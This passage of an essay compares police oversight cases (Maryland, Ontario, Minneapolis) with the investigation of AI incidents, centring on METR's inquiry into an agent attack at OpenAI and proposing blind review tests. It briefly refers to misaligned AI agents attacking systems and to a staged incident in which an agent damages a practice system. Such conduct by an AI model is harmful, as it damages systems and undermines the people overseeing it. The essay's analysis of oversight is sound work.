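Three reviewers examined each file separately. They couldn't see the office's ruling or, at first, the dead person's race. They saw autopsy photographs last because these showed skin colour. After seeing them, reviewers changed their ruling only nine times in 255 reviews. If the three disagreed, they met online and tried to reach a unanimous ruling, but unanimity wasn't required.

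| Deaths | Number | Office's homicide rulings | Reviewers' unanimous homicide rulings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 87 | 12 | 48 |
| Police applied the restraint | 68 | 5 | 35 |
| Someone else applied it | 19 | 7 | 13 |
| Office cited delirium or agitation as a cause | 42 | 1 | 25 |
| Office did not | 45 | 11 | 23 |

The reviewers agreed with all 12 of the office's homicide rulings and ruled 36 more deaths homicides. In 21 of those 36, all three reviewers had decided on homicide before discussing the case. The other 15 rulings came after a discussion, in which one confident reviewer may have swayed the other two.

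Forensic pathologists often disagree about these deaths, and the three reviewers gave the same initial ruling in only 38 of the 87 cases. But ordinary disagreement should produce some changes in each direction, and no reviewer changed a homicide ruling to anything else. The office was evidently using a stricter standard for homicide or applying the usual one differently.

It is harder to say whether the office favoured the police. Among the deaths that the reviewers judged homicides, the office had ruled otherwise in 30 of 35 police cases and 6 of 13 others, a gap of 40 percentage points (95 per cent range roughly 10 to 69). A standard that was equally strict for everyone wouldn't readily produce that gap. But the police cases may have differed medically from the rest, and the reviewers were also less likely to call a police case a homicide. They knew when police were involved, because hiding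 it would have meant removing details, such as handcuffs, that mattered to the cause of death.

Much of the disagreement comes from a discredited medical theory, "excited delirium", which held that a state of extreme agitation could kill a person by itself. The office had cited delirium or agitation in 24 of the 36 reclassified deaths. Medical organisations have since rejected the diagnosis, and some of the research on the dangers of restraint appeared after the deaths. A pathologist who believed the theory would have reached the same rulings as one who wanted to protect the police.

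The reviewers may have had their own biases, since they had volunteered for a well-publicised audit of restraint deaths and attended a talk on how to classify such deaths. The audit also did not review another office's rulings, so Maryland's may have been typical of the time. Still, in 30 of the 36 cases at least two reviewers called Maryland's ruling unreasonable, which is a stronger criticism than saying they would have ruled differently.

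The medical examiner's office was not part of any police force, so the audit shows that a separate organisation won't necessarily reach the same findings as an outsider. It also shows that reviewers are limited by what is in someone else's file. Only two files included video. In 33 cases, all three reviewers thought the information about how long the restraint had lasted was inadequate, and by then it was much too late to collect more.

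### What happened after the audit

The governor authorized the attorney general to review the audited cases. The attorney general limited the review to 41: the 36 and five more in which two of the three reviewers had chosen homicide. By December 2025, nine of 13 local prosecutors had handed over complete files, three were still compiling theirs, and Harford County's had not replied. The attorney general's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025) also mentions lost files and a lack of dedicated funding. The attorney general's office normally represents some of the state agencies involved, so it had to separate the lawyers who defend those agencies from the ones reviewing the deaths.

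Mary Croker, whose case was one of the 41, died in 2010 after a struggle with Baltimore County police, who had put her face down on the ground. Witnesses said she tried to stab an officer with a pen and reached for his gun. In August 2026 the office announced in *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review* (2026) that it lacked the evidence to reopen the case. It reached the same conclusion about Tawon Boyd's case in September, according to CBS News' *Maryland AG's office declines to reopen Tawon Boyd case*, and about Thomas Rawls's in November, according to WCBM's *Maryland OAG finds no basis to reopen investigation* (2026).

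These decisions don't contradict the audit, since a medical examiner can call a death a homicide without implying a crime. A prosecutor also has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and in these cases would have to rely on old records made by the people under suspicion. More surprisingly, the medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 rulings by August 2026. Maryland paid for a careful review but did not require the office to act on it.

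### Former police and uncooperative police in Ontario

In *Oversight Unseen* (2008), Ontario's ombudsman, André Marin, who had once directed the province's Special Investigations Unit, found the unit too steeped in police culture and too reluctant to object when forces reported incidents late or delayed interviews. Michael Tulloch, a judge, recommended in his 2017 review of police oversight that former officers make up no more than half the investigators on a team. That seems a sensible compromise, because a team needs people who can process a shooting scene, and in most places the police train them.

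Neither review could show how many cases the former officers had got wrong, because nobody had given the same cases to a team without former officers. The effects of poor cooperation were easier to see. In 2009 a provincial police officer shot Levi Schaeffer dead in a remote part of northern Ontario, where the only surviving witnesses were the officer and his partner. Both had a lawyer review drafts of their notes before they wrote the official version. The unit's director, Ian Scott, decided that he couldn't rely on the notes enough to say what had probably happened, so he had no grounds for a charge. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that officers must finish their notes before consulting a lawyer.

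Replacing every former officer in the unit would not have improved the notes. An AI company could easily have the same problem, since lawyers often direct the first inquiry and may review what engineers write about it.

### The evidence dispute in Minneapolis

In January 2026, federal officers shot three people during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis, killing Renee Good and Alex Pretti and wounding Julio Sosa-Celis. Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, which investigates serious crimes for the state, had trained investigators, could get a warrant, and had no obvious reason to protect the officers.

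State investigators couldn't get the evidence. In a federal court complaint, the State of Minnesota (2026) alleges that federal agencies promised to cooperate after the first two shootings, then took sole possession of what they had collected. It also alleges that immigration officers physically blocked state investigators at the scene of Pretti's death, even after a judge had issued a warrant giving them access.

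Bloomberg Government's *Minnesota Loses Bid to Force US to Preserve Pretti Evidence* (2026) reports that on February 2 a federal judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring the Department of Homeland Security to preserve the evidence. He saw no sign that the department would fail to preserve it under its own procedures. Then, in March, Minnesota sued for the evidence itself. The Justice Department has maintained that the state has no jurisdiction over killings by federal officers, according to Courthouse News' *Minnesota sues feds for evidence in Pretti, Good slayings*. State officials reply that they don't trust the federal government to investigate itself.

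On July 13 the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026), which prosecutes crimes in Minneapolis, announced that the state had obtained hard drives of previously withheld evidence in all three shootings. The county attorney, Mary Moriarty, expected to receive everything. But in October, Schoenbaum (2026) reported that the Trump administration had stopped sharing evidence again, according to the state's court filings. Minnesota was still seeking recordings of key interviews and the phones of the officers involved in the killings of Good and Pretti.

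Nobody can yet compare what state and federal investigators would conclude, because the state has spent most of the year trying to see the evidence. Formal independence achieves little without that access. Partial access is also risky, because whoever holds the evidence can influence which conclusions it supports by choosing when to start and stop sharing it.

A private AI company would be less able than the federal government to resist a state investigation. It can't normally claim that a state lacks jurisdiction over it, and a court could punish it for defying a warrant. An incident in which a federal agency was using the model would be a closer parallel. In the strike on the school in Minab, for instance, a state investigator would have no realistic way to get the Pentagon's records.

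### Applying the tests to AI investigators

The table sets METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack beside the two police examples.

| Question | Maryland audit | Minnesota's investigators | METR at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the investigators? | The state | The state | OpenAI, by inviting METR |
| Who paid? | The state | The state | METR, though OpenAI supplied free use of its models |
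| Who set the scope? | Designers the state appointed | The state, over federal objections | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with METR |
| Who could cut the report? | The state | The state | OpenAI |
| Who held the evidence? | The medical examiner's office | Mostly the federal government | OpenAI |

METR admits in a footnote that concern about future invitations influenced its report, and it gives two reasons for that concern. Its work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about misaligned models. The first reason, protecting its own access, is a classic way for investigators to become captured by the companies they investigate. The second is a reasonable judgement about the public interest, but it influences the wording in the same direction.

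METR deserves credit for the disclosure, and few police oversight bodies have written anything as frank. But readers can't tell from it which sentences would have been harsher. METR could make that checkable by hashing each draft before OpenAI comments on it and publishing the hashes with the final report. A regulator or court that later obtained the drafts could then confirm that they were genuine and compare them with the published version.

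METR contradicted OpenAI about the agents' main motive, so it was not simply repeating the company's account. But OpenAI could tolerate a disagreement about the agents fairly easily. The hardest findings for the company would have been about its own staff, whom the agreed questions didn't cover. When investigators can't ask about managers, the investigation's scope can protect the company even if the report is completely candid.

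Shared careers are common in this field too. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' chains of thought. Both organisations test AI companies' models, and both men later joined OpenAI. An evaluator who might want a job at a company has some reason not to embarrass it. Former employees may also own shares in the company they are assessing.

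No one has measured whether investigators' ties to AI companies change their findings. Banning moves between these companies and evaluators would exclude many people who understand the systems, and a small field would quickly run short of investigators. Evaluators could instead publish each investigator's past employers and shareholdings, and bar anyone from investigating a company while discussing a job there.

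Money and careers can also bias investigators toward finding danger. Groups founded to warn about dangerous AI may attract staff and donations by finding it, so an investigator who reaches an alarming conclusion isn't necessarily independent.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators also depend on employees who know what to look for. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

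The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI ran the investigation itself, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and it would find it hard to give evaluators access if employees ignored the agreed limits. But even if the dismissals were fully justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. They could leave out a remark that would have led an investigator to the right log, without anyone knowing it was missing.

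A clear agreement would reduce the problem. Before an inquiry starts, the company could tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with investigators without asking permission, and promise not to discipline them for staying within those limits. Anthropic's agreement with METR does part of this by letting employees share confidential information. An independent person could hear any dispute about whether someone had exceeded the limits.

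### A comparison that could settle the question

OpenAI and METR both published findings about the Hugging Face attack, but comparing them reveals little about whether independent investigators would reach different findings. OpenAI selected the transcripts METR read, and it drew on METR's work when writing its own report. A proper test would need blind second reviews, in which another team examines the same incident without knowing the first team's conclusions.

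Suppose researchers collect incidents from several developers and remove the companies' names and conclusions. They give the same records of each incident to the developer's staff, to evaluators of the kind companies invite, and to investigators chosen and paid by a public body. The teams answer identical questions about severity, the main cause and whether staff missed a warning, and they submit their answers before any discussion. A second team of each kind should repeat the work, because Maryland's experience shows how often equally qualified experts disagree.

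If two invited teams disagreed about the main cause in 20 per cent of incidents, and an invited team and a public one disagreed in 35 per cent, the extra 15 points would be associated with the kind of investigator. With only 40 incidents, that difference would be uncertain by about 19 points either way. Researchers would need roughly 135 incidents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. There haven't been that many serious incidents with good records, so most of the cases would have to be minor incidents and near misses.

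The direction of the disagreements would be informative much sooner. Ordinary error should make invited investigators harsher than the public team about as often as it makes them milder. If they were milder in nine of ten disagreements, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

A milder finding could still be correct, so researchers could check accuracy by including staged incidents whose causes they already know. For example, a developer might have a manager follow a script and dismiss an alert, then let an agent damage a practice system. The teams would receive the logs and emails without being told that the incident was staged, and researchers would count how many teams identified the manager's decision as a cause.

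Blind review of a shared file tests investigators' judgement but can't reveal what the developer left out. Some teams would therefore have to gather their own evidence, with the power to search the company's systems and interview its staff. If their findings differed from those of teams that saw only what the developer selected, the cause would be access to evidence rather than leniency, and a rule about who employs the investigators would do little to fix it.
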